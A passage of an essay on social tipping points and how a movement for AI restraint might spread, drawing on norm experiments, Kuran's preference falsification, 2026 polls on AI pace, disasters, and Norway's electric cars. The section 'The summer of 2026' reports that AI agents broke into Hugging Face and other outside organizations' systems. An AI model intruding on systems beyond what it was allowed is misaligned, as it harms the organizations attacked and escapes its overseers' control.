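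The proof assumes that the campaign wins over everyone it approaches, but real opponents are harder to convince. In a field experiment in 122 communities in Sudan, the people who most favoured cutting beforehand were the least likely to respond. If the three people in the example who are hardest to convince refuse, the campaign achieves nothing. Once the researchers added this resistance to the model, the choice of target made much less difference.

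People also tend to mix with others who share their views. When Efferson and colleagues added this to the simulations, targeting a random sample usually worked best because it placed a few converts in every circle of acquaintances. Converts who know each other can change their own circle without ever reaching the next one. In small campaigns, a little clustering helped because the new behaviour could become established somewhere before it had to spread.

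All these choices mattered less than the views people held before the campaign began. Change spread widely whatever the campaign did if most people were already open to it, and hardly anyone followed the converts if most were strongly opposed. A campaign's choice of target made a difference only between these extremes. Some populations had no tipping point at all, even though everybody in them wanted to do what most others did. Efferson and colleagues suggest a rough way to recognize such a population. If many people follow the old practice, many others don't, and they live side by side, then social influence could already have tipped the community but hasn't.

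For AI, this is a reason to doubt how much can be achieved by persuading the people who come to a talk on catastrophic risk. At an AI company, they are likely to be members of the safety team. If three of them refuse to work on a launch, their colleagues may decide that this is what safety people do. Three refusals spread across product engineering, sales and the computing team would be harder to dismiss, and each would be seen by people who have never discussed the matter with anyone from safety. But engineers in those teams are also less likely to refuse.

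### When the new behaviour belongs to the other side

In 1956 a council of local male leaders in the Meru district of Kenya banned genital cutting. Many residents saw the council as a tool of the colonial power. Over the next three years thousands of people defied the ban, and girls often cut each other with razor blades. Efferson and colleagues cite this as a case where trying to end a practice turned it into a way of standing up to outsiders.

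Group identity can do this even without a colonial history. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 805 Americans around the 2020 presidential election. The 68 groups started with 12 members each, either all Democrats or all Republicans, but the players didn't know that they shared a party. In each round, players were paired at random and each chose one of two buttons. A player earned 200 points for matching the partner's choice and 50 for not matching. In the rounds that counted, 100 points were worth a dollar.

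After a group had settled on one button, the researchers changed the payoffs for a random half of its members. These players now earned 350 points for pressing the other button, whatever their partners did. The rest kept the old payoffs, so they had to decide whether to follow.

In some groups the buttons carried the symbols @ and #. In the others they carried pictures, one of a triumphant Donald Trump and one of a triumphant Joe Biden. The pictures had no effect on anyone's earnings. These are the shares of players who pressed the new button in the final round, worked out from the regression results of Ehret and colleagues:

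| Buttons | Players paid to switch | Players not paid to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral symbols | 94% | 76% |
| Party pictures | 66% | 22% |

With neutral symbols, the change spread well beyond the players who were paid to switch. With party pictures, a third of the paid players turned down 350 points in favour of 200 at most, and most of the unpaid players didn't switch. The groups kept mismatching and losing money until the session ended, rather than returning to their old norm.

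Ehret and colleagues measure the spread with a number they call the spillover. If φ is the share of the group that the researchers paid and q the share that ends up with the new behaviour, the spillover is

(q − φ) / (1 − φ)

when q is larger than φ. (When q is smaller, the divisor is φ.) A value of 1 means that everyone switched, and 0 means that no more people switched than the researchers had paid. The average was 0.69 with neutral symbols and −0.13 with party pictures, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. That zero hides some imitation. Among unpaid players in the picture groups, use of the new button rose from about 1 percent to 22 percent, but this only roughly made up for the paid players who refused.

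The test was extreme because the researchers chose people who felt warmly about one candidate and coldly about the other, and ran the sessions between late October and mid-December 2020. Few people feel as strongly about an AI audit as those players did about Trump and Biden, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over. The explanation still looks sound, because the players with the strongest feelings about the parties were the least willing to switch in the picture groups, while such feelings made no detectable difference in the neutral groups.

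Before the payoffs changed, groups with party pictures agreed on a button much faster than groups with symbols, because every member could guess which button the others would like. A movement for AI restraint that became identified with one party could also grow quickly at first, and its organizers might mistake this for the start of a cascade. The growth would stop when the party had no more members to recruit.

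In his comment on the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, Efferson describes such a society in terms of thresholds, the share of people who must change before a given person will. People fall into two clusters, one that likes the new behaviour and one that likes the old. Suppose each cluster is half the population, with thresholds of up to 30 percent in the first and above 70 percent in the second. The change spreads through the first cluster and stops at 50 percent, twice the well-known tipping point of 25 percent. If the two groups define themselves against each other, the change can even reverse, because each convert on one side gives the other side another reason to refuse.

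The same thing can happen between companies or countries. If restraint becomes known as Anthropic's cause, a rival that adopts it seems to concede that Anthropic was right. Similarly, China has called American talk of pacing a "Cold War tactic", a view that resembles what many people in Meru thought of the council.

Ehret and colleagues suggest weakening the association between the behaviour and the group before promoting the behaviour. Their example is a Covid-19 advertisement in which CNN showed a face mask, explained that it was not a political statement, and only then asked people to wear one. They know of no evidence that the advertisement worked, and note that conservative Republicans have little trust in CNN. For AI, the comparable step would be for people from both parties, and from several companies, to ask for the same rule at the same time. The next section covers polls on how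 far the American public already divides by party on AI.

### What the 3.5 percent rule counts

Activists often quote a much smaller number than 25 percent. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that no government in a set of historical cases had withstood a challenge that involved 3.5 percent of the population at its peak. A movement of that size seems within reach, since 3.5 percent is about one person in 29.

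According to an overview by the Commons Library, an online collection for activists, the original data behind the number covered 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or gain independence for a territory. For nonviolent campaigns, Chenoweth usually counted the people at the largest single demonstration. The figure leaves out people who came to smaller events, gave money or quietly sympathized, though they usually far outnumbered those counted.

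This makes 3.5 percent a poor measure of what it takes to win. A movement that can bring one person in 29 onto the streets on the same day must already have organizers, money and a lot of public sympathy. These advantages may be what defeats the government, and the size of the crowd may be a sign of them. The crowd can also contribute directly by disrupting the economy and persuading officials to change sides.

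The 3.5% rule has at least one clear exception. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, Chenoweth (2024) reports that the movement in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014 failed decisively even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. Most of the nonviolent mass movements that succeeded also never reached 3.5 percent. Chenoweth therefore calls the rule a tendency rather than a law, and thinks momentum, organization and leadership probably matter as much as size.

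Chenoweth also warns that the 3.5 percent figure may not apply to movements that seek a reform rather than a new government. The movements in the data were not trying to reach 3.5 percent, because nobody had heard of the rule before 2013. Nobody knows whether it still holds when organizers aim for the number and skip the years of preparation that used to come before it. *Social movements and the (mis)use of research* makes a similar, friendly criticism of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Circumstances may also have changed. The Ash Center at Harvard, which houses Chenoweth's research group, estimates that about 90 percent of mass movements for democracy have been defeated since 2010.

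### Marchers and committed minorities

The movement for AI restraint is far below all of these numbers. A march in London in February 2026 drew over 300 people, roughly 0.0004 percent of the United Kingdom's population of about 69 million. Reaching 3.5 percent would take 2.4 million people, 8,000 times as many. Another London march on 21 November drew "hundreds", which is too vague to show whether the movement had grown, but even 900 people would be only 0.0013 percent of the population.

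Protests on 20 October 2026 reportedly took place in more than 50 US cities. If 1,000 people had turned out in each of 50 cities, the total of 50,000 would have been about 0.015 percent of Americans. Reaching 3.5 percent would have taken almost 240,000 people in each city.

These percentages do not prove that the movement must fail, because it demands laws and company policies, which governments and companies sometimes grant to much smaller movements than those that bring down a regime. The percentages also couldn't be compared with the 25 percent in the naming game even if they were a thousand times higher, because marchers and members of a committed minority do different things.

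In the naming game, committed players cost their partners money in every round. Someone who marches for companies to stop or slow the training of more powerful AI models, but still uses AI at work, puts no such pressure on anyone. Even a marcher who gives up AI altogether has adopted a different behaviour from the one the march is meant to bring about, since hardly any marchers train models.

The population that matters for a critical mass is therefore the staff of an AI developer. Three hundred people are a negligible share of the British public, but if a developer had 2,000 technical staff, 300 of them would be 15 percent, and they would meet the other 85 percent every day at reviews and in meetings. That is still below the naming game's threshold, and the work of Andreoni and colleagues implies that employees who risk their careers need better odds than players who risk ten cents. A march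 can help to create such a minority if employees see it and conclude that they would have support outside the company.

### Which message brings people in

Many people in the movement fear that AI could lead to human extinction, but tests of campaign messages suggest that warning of extinction is a weak way to recruit others. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, tested messages on 3,467 British adults in March 2026, and extinction was the least mobilizing theme. It also came last in a separate study of 1,063 respondents, published in November 2025.

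Campaigners who talk about jobs or children's safety instead of extinction would attract people with different demands. A parent who worries about what a chatbot tells their child can get what they want from age checks and content filters. Someone who fears for their job may be satisfied with retraining, severance pay or a tax on automation. A frontier developer could accept all of this and still train its next model on schedule. The coalition would shrink after each concession, leaving the people who had been marching about extinction at the beginning.

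The unpopular message may still be worth some use, because tests of this kind usually compare average responses, and as Granovetter's crowd showed, an average can reveal little about a cascade. A message that persuades one reader in a hundred to resign from an AI company and has no effect on the rest will score badly in a survey, but it may do more for restraint than one that makes all hundred slightly more willing to sign a petition. Neither result settles whether the extinction message works this way on the few people who might become instigators.

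A coalition would hold together better around a demand that serves all its members. For example, a rule that no company may release a powerful model until an independent body has tested it could cover both harm to children and the dangers that frighten the marchers. The rule would not by itself slow training, because a company can keep training a model and using it internally while it waits for permission to release it. Those who want slower development would have to make sure the rule covers training and internal use from the start, while the parents and the workers still need their votes.

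## Hidden majorities and the events that reveal them

In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, groups kept choosing blue after most of their members had come to prefer green, and a poll was enough to get five out of six groups to switch. Each of those groups had a hidden majority, meaning most members agreed but did not know it or did not show it. The economist Timur Kuran believes whole countries can be in the same position, and he uses the idea to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure in early 1989 but were collapsing one after another by November.

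### Why hardly anyone expected 1989

In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran borrows an example from the Czech playwright Václav Havel. A greengrocer puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" among his onions and carrots. He doesn't care about the slogan, but he might get into trouble if he didn't display it. Passers-by see one more shopkeeper going along with the government, which gives them a reason to do the same. Kuran calls the greengrocer's behaviour preference falsification, which means expressing a view you don't hold because you would be penalised for expressing your real one.

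In Kuran's model, people speak out against the government once the discomfort of pretending to support it outweighs the punishment they expect. The discomfort is greatest for those who dislike the government most. The risk of punishment shrinks as more people speak out, because the police can't arrest everybody.

A small example with invented numbers shows what follows. Ten people live under a government they all dislike. The expected punishment for speaking out is 100 points while all ten are silent, and it falls by 10 points with each person who speaks. Their discomfort at keeping quiet, in the same points, is

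105, 82, 73, 64, 55, 46, 37, 28, 19, 10

The first person speaks out and the punishment drops to 90, but that is still above the second person's limit of 82, so the protest ends there. Suppose instead that the government looks slightly weaker, so the punishment starts at 90 and falls by 9 points each time someone speaks out. After the first person speaks, the second faces a punishment of 81 and speaks too. The third then faces 72, just below their limit of 73, and so on until all ten are protesting. The expected punishment fell by a tenth, and nobody's opinion of the government changed.

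Granovetter took each person's threshold as given, but Kuran explained where thresholds come from, and so what could lower everybody's at once. In 1989 thresholds fell mainly because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had signalled that he would not send troops to rescue allied governments. In Leipzig, where people had begun to march on Monday evenings, about 70,000 turned out on 9 October, and the security forces let them pass. Well over 100,000 came a week later. The Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

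Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken soon after the revolution, in which 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise and only 5 percent said they had expected it. He argues that the surprise was unavoidable because people had hidden their opinions from the dissidents and from one another, as well as from the secret police.

The theory is much better at explaining a revolution than at predicting one. A country may be quiet because most people are content, or because a majority longs for change but hides it. Kuran points out that asking people afterwards doesn't settle which was true, because once a government has fallen, its former supporters have reasons to lie. Anyone who claims that many engineers at AI companies secretly want to slow down faces the same difficulty.

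### Knowing what the others know

Suppose the ten tenants of a house all think their rent is too high. Each knows only their own opinion, so nobody dares to start a rent strike. Then each of them, while alone in the landlord's office, sees the results of an anonymous survey of the tenants. Now all ten know that everyone agrees, but they still pay, because each believes the other nine haven't seen the survey and will be too frightened to join in. The strike becomes possible only when somebody reads the results aloud in the hallway with everyone present, because each tenant then knows that the others also know everyone agrees.

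Game theorists call this last state common knowledge. People need it for any action that is dangerous alone but safe in a group. The marchers in Leipzig created it every Monday, because each could see the crowd and knew the crowd could see them. A published opinion poll doesn't quite create it, because its readers can't be sure who else has read it or believes it.

### The gap on climate

For *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. They asked each person whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming, and then how many out of 100 people in their country would do so. Sixty-nine percent were willing, but the average guess was 43 percent. People guessed too low in every country.

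Gregg Sparkman, Nathaniel Geiger and Elke Weber (2022) found an even larger gap on climate policy among more than 6,000 Americans. Between 66 and 80 percent supported measures such as a carbon tax, depending on the measure, but respondents guessed on average that only 37 to 43 percent of Americans did.

Some of the gap in the first study may arise because people judge their own generosity by what they would like to pay and other people's by what those people would actually pay. That explanation works less well for the second study, because supporting a policy in a survey requires no payment. Fear of the police doesn't explain the second gap, but Americans who favour a carbon tax may talk about it less than its opponents do.

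Telling people the truth about what others think and do has had mixed results. In an experiment with American adults, Andre and his co-authors told some participants how many Americans try to fight global warming. Those participants gave more money to a climate charity than the others did, and the effect was strongest among people who doubted that climate change was a threat.

The clearest change in behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia, where Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied 500 young married men in Riyadh. Most of them privately thought that women should be free to work outside the home, and most underestimated how many other men agreed. Of the men who learned how many agreed, 32 percent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of those who did not. Months later, the wives of the informed men were also more likely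 to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home, though the researchers could not establish that more of them had found one.

In a much larger test, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tried eleven short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. One corrected what participants believed about other people's concern for the climate. None of the eleven got people to put more effort into a dull task that paid for planting trees. In Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2019) told university students before a pro-democracy march how many of their fellow students planned to attend. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had thought became less likely to go.

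The Saudi men held back because they expected other men to disapprove, and they had a sign-up form in front of them. The Hong Kong students could reason that a large march didn't need them. So it matters whether other people's support makes an action safer or makes it seem unnecessary. An engineer who is afraid to object to a launch is in the same position as the Saudi men, while a citizen wondering whether to write to a senator about AI may well be in the same position as the students.

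### What Americans think about the pace of AI

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls, each of 1,005 to 2,140 people. Fox News and The Economist/YouGov surveyed registered voters, and the other three surveyed adults in general.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | Question (shortened) | Too fast, slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
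|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64% | 54% | 60% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Should US AI companies stop research and development, slow it down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% | 68% | 41% | 58% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should US AI companies stop or slow down developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% | not published | not published | not published |
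| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% | 76% | 54% | not separate |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% | 82% | 59% | 74% |

The lowest and highest figures come from polls only about a week apart. CBS News asked only about speed, and 37 percent preferred the current pace. Quinnipiac gave a reason for slowing down and said when the slowdown would end, and only 14 percent preferred the current pace. The two pollsters also reach people in different ways, so the wording may not account for all of the 22 points. Still, many people who dislike the idea of holding back a technology could plausibly be willing to wait for a safety check.

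A majority of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast in three of the four polls with a party breakdown, although President Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI, wins". But the gap between the parties may be growing. Democrats were 10 points ahead of Republicans in January and 22 to 27 points ahead in the autumn, mostly because the Democratic figures were higher. The questions differed, so their wording could explain the wider gap. It could also be an early sign that restraint is becoming one party's cause, which would make it harder to spread to the other. Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats have "seized on" the administration's resistance to regulation as a line of attack.

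Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI yet. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times and Siena poll from the same month that found a small Republican advantage.

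It is unclear whether this majority is hidden. Americans risk nothing by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast, so Kuran's mechanism hardly applies to them. They could still be wrong about each other's views, as they are on climate. Andre and Sparkman asked people what they thought other Americans believed, but none of the five pollsters did, so the size of any gap between actual and perceived support for AI regulation is unknown.

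The closest substitute is a survey of what congressional staff believe about voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), conducted in spring, senior staff named the three issues they expected to matter most to voters in November. Six percent included AI or data centres, while 93 percent included the cost of living. The survey measured how important staff thought AI was to voters, and they were not far wrong about that, but it didn't measure which side they thought voters were on.

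### Why the majority has not changed policy

Very few Americans mention AI unless somebody brings it up. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Twenty-eight percent named the government or poor leadership and 12 percent immigration, but fewer than 1 percent named the advance of computers or technology, the category that would include AI. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026), 1 percent of likely voters in contested congressional districts picked AI as the top priority for Congress. Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) reports which one issue voters most wanted to hear candidates talk about. The published answers go down to 4 percent and don't include AI.

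AI looks far more important when pollsters put it on a list. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 8–12 October in which 35 percent counted AI among the most important issues for their vote, compared with 85 percent for the economy and 64 percent for the war with Iran. NDTV's *Trump, Iran, Economy* adds that AI regulation was among the most important factors in an Emerson poll in September. A list reminds people of issues they care about but would not have thought of, and they get no such reminder from an election campaign that never mentions AI.

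A legislator who ignores the majority therefore risks little. Suppose 77 percent of a senator's voters want AI companies to slow down, and she votes against a bill that would require it. If one in a hundred of those voters turns against her, she loses less than 0.8 percent of the vote. That loss could decide a very close race, but she might win back as many votes with a promise on another issue, such as fuel prices.

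The majority also hasn't agreed on what it wants. About 8 in 10 Americans think it is very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). But about half say the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Twenty-seven percent of workers worry that technology will make their job obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026). Concern about AI's effect on the environment has also grown over the past year, according to PBS News's *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). A truck driver who fears for his job and a neighbour who worries about the power grid can both tell a pollster that AI is moving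 too fast but support different bills.

EconoTimes reports that 86 percent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. This demand stands out and is specific enough to write into law, although a standard could be so weak that every model passes.

The hidden majority in Leipzig also benefited from having a known place and time to gather, on Monday evenings. People who think AI is moving too fast have no equivalent. They could stop using a chatbot, but nobody would notice, and the company would go on training its next model.

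Data centres are the exception, because a planned building has an address, a public hearing and a council vote. EconoTimes quotes Quinnipiac University professor Tamilla Triantoro as saying that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". So far AI is failing that test, with 72 percent opposed to an AI data centre in their own community and 21 percent in favour. Just before the November elections, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 42 percent of registered voters considered limits on data-centre construction very important or the most important issue (*Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections*, 2026).

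If enough communities refused new data centers, AI development could slow, because companies need them to train larger models. But a developer who loses a vote in one county can apply in the next, and the model can be trained there instead. Many opponents would be satisfied with that, because they were worried about their electricity bills or the noise.

### Eleven hundred signatures

Kuran's model fits the staff of AI companies better than it fits the public. An engineer who says publicly that his employer is moving too fast may lose a promotion, his team's goodwill or his job. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026.

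The number of signatures at launch matters. If a letter opens with three names and waits for others, those three people carry all the risk. When 1,100 people have signed in private before publication, nobody has to stand alone, and a company that wanted to retaliate would have to punish many engineers whom its rivals would gladly hire. Publication also does for employees what reading the survey aloud did for the tenants, because those who see the letter know that their coworkers have seen it too.

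The letter cannot show whether most staff agree with it. Employees who are happy with the pace had no reason to sign, and those who object to it but were afraid to sign are not counted either. The total also combines several companies, so it doesn't show what share of staff signed at any one of them.

Signing the letter also doesn't make someone part of a committed minority, since a signer gives their name once and can go straight back to training models. The letter may still encourage others to speak up. If the signers keep their jobs and their standing, their colleagues will expect less punishment, and in Kuran's model this alone can be enough to make people voice opinions they already held. A few dismissals would have the opposite effect. Several chief executives called for a slowdown themselves in September, which probably reduced the fear of punishment further, since a company can't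 easily discipline an employee for agreeing with its chief executive.

### Accidents and how long people remember them

A letter reveals opinions that people already hold, but an accident can change them. Writers on AI safety use "warning shot" to mean an incident in which an AI system does enough harm to alarm people but not so much that they can no longer respond. Some prefer a wider term, "risk awareness moment", for the point at which enough of the people who matter fear an AI catastrophe that drastic measures become politically possible. An accident, a film, a book or a steady run of unsettling research results could bring this about. The change can also be gradual, and some groups may reach this point later than others or not at all. Engineers, for example, may reach it years before senators do.

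The wider term doesn't imply that anyone will act. Governments may be convinced of the danger but have too little time to act. They may decide that the benefits of AI are worth the danger, or two governments may agree on the danger but not trust each other to stop.

Polls on nuclear power give some idea of how long alarm lasts. In 1977, 69 percent of Americans polled by CBS News and The New York Times approved of building more nuclear plants. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Approval was 46 percent just after the accident and 34 percent after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and had recovered to 57 percent by 2008. The first two polls were nearly two years apart, so the accident may not explain the whole first drop, but approval clearly stayed low for a long time.

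The disaster at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 was far worse than Three Mile Island, but its effect on American opinion was brief. CBS found that approval of new plants had fallen to 43 percent within two weeks. But Gallup found that 57 percent of people favoured nuclear energy both just before the disaster and a year later. Distance probably explains part of the difference between the two accidents' effects. Chernobyl may also explain part of it, because it renewed people's fears seven years after Three Mile Island.

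Fear of terrorism lasted longer but has faded too. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) cites Gallup polls in which 46 percent of Americans called terrorism the country's top problem a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and fewer than 1 percent did in August 2026. But the agency that Congress created two months after the attacks still screens passengers at American airports. Concern has to last only until somebody turns it into a law or an institution, which then has its own staff, budget and defenders.

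How lawmakers respond to an event depends on the plans and support already in place. Less than four months after Fukushima, the German parliament voted to close all the country's nuclear plants by 2022. Germany had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had already passed a phase-out law in 2002, which Angela Merkel's government had loosened only the year before the disaster. American politicians saw the same disaster, but they had no comparable plan ready and no majority in favor of one, and their reactors kept running.

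### The summer of 2026

AI had its own series of accidents in 2026. Agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and models from Anthropic and Meta also intruded on outside organizations. These were the most capable systems in the world, and several companies had to admit to the intrusions within a few months. If small warnings are enough to move the public, these incidents should have moved it.

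There is little good evidence on whether they did. The Fox News poll in January and The Economist/YouGov poll in October both sampled registered voters, and the share who thought AI was moving too fast was 12 points higher in October. But Fox asked about the use of AI and YouGov about its advance, so the difference can't be attributed to what happened over the summer. The January figure does show that most voters were uneasy well before any agent had broken into Hugging Face.

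Gallup's question about the most important problem is better suited to a comparison because its wording stays the same. In April, 1 percent of respondents named technology, and in every other month from January to July fewer than 1 percent did. But the July interviews ended on the 19th, only days after the attack on Hugging Face. At most, they suggest that the first news of the attack didn't push AI up the list. They were too early to show how people reacted over the rest of the summer.

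Most voters may not have been shaken, because the victims were organizations and their computers. The incidents caused no deaths or evacuations, gave television little to film, and competed for attention with a war and rising prices. People in the industry could understand much better what it meant that an agent had gone where nobody had sent it. By September, OpenAI had paused some of its training, and heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace. The summer may have been a risk awareness moment for people in the industry but not for voters, though the company heads also had other reasons to speak up.

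### Why waiting for a disaster is a poor plan

Some people think governments will act only after something much worse. According to Gardels in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the head of a leading AI company told the AI scientist Stuart Russell that he expected governments to do nothing until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He considered that the best case, because the alternative was that governments would still do nothing and a larger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe would follow.

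This forecast may be right, but a plan based on it would need a disaster large enough to make governments act and small enough to leave them able to, and nobody can arrange that. An AI system able to cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl may also be close to being able to cause one from which there is no recovery, so the time between the warning and the catastrophe could be very short. The plan also means hoping for serious harm, since Chernobyl itself poisoned a region and drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes.

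The reaction might also work against restraint. If a terrorist group used an AI model to attack a power grid, a government might restrict public access to such models while paying for more powerful ones to defend the country. If a rival state's system caused the damage, it could lead to demands to build faster. People may also get used to a long run of smaller accidents, so that an event that would have shocked many people in 2024 gets half a day of news coverage in 2028.

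The German phase-out went quickly because people had argued about it for decades and most of the law already existed. Supporters of independent safety standards for AI can prepare for a disaster now by writing the bill, deciding which agency would enforce it and finding sponsors in both parties. Some of this work would be useful even if no disaster came, because the existing majority lacks a definite bill.

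## Falling costs and technologies that spread by themselves

The first people to abandon a norm usually lose out, as the players who chose green too early did. With some technologies, that loss shrinks with every sale. Early buyers pay a high price, but manufacturers learn from filling their orders, so later buyers pay less. Solar panels and electric cars have spread this way, and they are the best evidence that positive tipping points exist. Powell, Smith and colleagues acknowledge in *Positive tipping points in technology, economy and society* that the evidence from other human systems is weaker, partly because researchers lack data and case studies.

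### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a regularity he had found in aeroplane factories. Each time the total number of planes built doubled, the labour that went into one plane fell by about the same percentage. Engineers have since found the pattern in many other products. As a formula, Wright's law is

cost = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here x₀ is the number of units built so far, C₀ is the current cost per unit, x is the total built by some later date, and b measures how steeply the cost falls. If each doubling of x cuts the cost by 20 percent, then 2^(−b) equals 0.8, and b is about 0.32.

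Suppose a new technology costs twice as much as its competitor, and its cost falls 20 percent each time cumulative output doubles. It costs 64 percent of its original price after two doublings and 51 percent after three. It reaches the competitor's price after about 3.1 doublings, or a little over nine years if output doubles every three years. The competitor's own price hardly changes in that time, because its makers have already built so many units that the next doubling may take decades.

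The result depends heavily on the learning rate, which is the percentage by which each doubling cuts the cost.

| Learning rate | Doublings needed to halve the cost | Growth in total output | Years, if output doubles every three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 | 9-fold | 9 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 96-fold | 20 |
| 5% | 13.5 | 11,700-fold | 41 |

A government can subsidize a ninefold expansion of a small industry but not an 11,700-fold one, so a technology whose costs fall slowly as production grows may never become cheap enough to sell without subsidies.

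Alkemade and colleagues conclude that technologies that can be mass-produced in identical modules, such as solar panels, and behaviours that people can easily imitate, such as cycling to work, tip most readily. The costs of nuclear plants, carbon capture and the renovation of old buildings fall slowly with experience, because each project is complicated and has to suit its own site. Green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with renewable electricity, is in between. It costs two to three times as much as hydrogen from fossil fuels. The machines that split the water get 18 percent cheaper with each doubling of the total built. If the cost of green hydrogen fell at that rate, it would match the cost of hydrogen from fossil fuels after 3.5 to 5.5 doublings. But electricity is also a large part of the cost, and building more of the machines doesn't make electricity cheaper.

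Wright's law does not establish whether building more units lowers the cost, or whether the cost falls for other reasons and leads people to buy more. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared Wright's law with a fixed percentage fall per year, using data on 62 technologies, and found that the two predicted costs almost equally well. Both produce the same curve when output grows at a steady rate. The direction of cause matters to a government deciding whether to subsidize early sales, because the subsidy is wasted if the price would have fallen anyway.

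### Electric cars in Norway

In the late 1980s, two members of the Norwegian pop group a-ha, together with an environmentalist and a professor of architecture, imported a converted Fiat Panda that could drive 46 kilometres on one charge. They wanted the government to make electric cars the cheapest and most convenient choice. According to Smith and colleagues, they refused to pay tolls and parking fines until the authorities impounded and auctioned the car. A sympathizer bought it and gave it back, and they repeated the protest, with the press watching each time.

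The campaigners were a committed minority, since they kept paying the price regardless of what other drivers did. They won by persuading the government to change what every driver paid, rather than by converting drivers one at a time. According to the Norwegian EV Association's *Norwegian EV policy*, electric cars became exempt from purchase tax in 1990, from tolls in 1997 and from the 25 percent value added tax (VAT) in 2001. They also got free municipal parking in 1999, access to bus lanes in 2005 and free ferries in 2009.

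Most of these privileges existed for a decade with little effect on sales, because there were hardly any good electric cars to buy. That changed when large manufacturers began to mass-produce them. The Nissan Leaf, for instance, reached Norway in 2011. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* (Lenton, Powell and colleagues, 2025) puts the tipping point at about 2012. The following figures from the Norwegian Road Federation show the share of new cars that were fully electric.

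| Year | Share of new cars |
|---|---|
| About 2010 | 1% |
| 2012 | 3% |
| 2015 | 17% |
| 2018 | 31% |
| 2019 | 42% |
| 2020 | 54% |
| 2021 | 65% |
| 2022 | 79% |
| 2023 | 82% |
| 2024 | 89% |
| 2025 | 96% |
| January–November 2026 | 98% |

Europa Press' *Noruega, a un paso de un nuevo récord de matriculaciones* (2026) reports that all but 473 of the 20,669 new cars registered in Norway in November 2026 were fully electric.

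If Lenton and colleagues have the date right, Norway's car market tipped when electric cars had a 3 percent share, and that share passed 25 percent only about six years later. A critical mass of a quarter of the population therefore doesn't help explain the tipping. The threshold was in the price of electric cars relative to petrol cars, which taxes changed. According to the University of Exeter's *Positive Tipping Points accelerate electric vehicle revolution* (2021), electric cars generally cost more than comparable petrol models at the time, but Norway's tax system had made them cheaper there.

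Norway's incentives for electric cars were expensive. The Norwegian Ministry of Transport's *Norway is electric* (2025) estimates that the state lost 640 billion kroner in revenue between 2007 and 2025, or more than 110,000 kroner per inhabitant, though part of the loss came from hybrids and more efficient petrol cars. The EV Association says that for a long time taxes on polluting cars helped to pay for the incentives without any loss of revenue. Both accounts can be true, but of different years. Alkemade and colleagues calculate that in Europe in 2023, a tax of $160 on each mid-range petrol or diesel car could have paid for a subsidy of $1,600 on each electric one, as long as ten conventional cars were sold for every electric car. Once nine out of ten new cars are electric, each remaining buyer of a petrol car would have to pay $14,400 to fund the same subsidy.

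Even when sales change this fast, the mix of cars on the road changes slowly. According to Il Messaggero's *Norvegia, immatricolazioni elettriche record al 98,8%, quota marchi cinesi al 22,5%* (2026), 36.1 percent of all cars in Norway were electric at the end of October 2026. The share has been rising by about four percentage points a year, and at that pace it would reach 90 percent in about 2040.

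Norway also had an unusually easy start. Alkemade and colleagues note that it gets almost all its electricity from hydropower and has no car manufacturers. Taxing petrol cars therefore didn't threaten a domestic carmaker, and Norway could leave building electric cars, and most of the learning about how to make them, to foreign companies.

### Solar power

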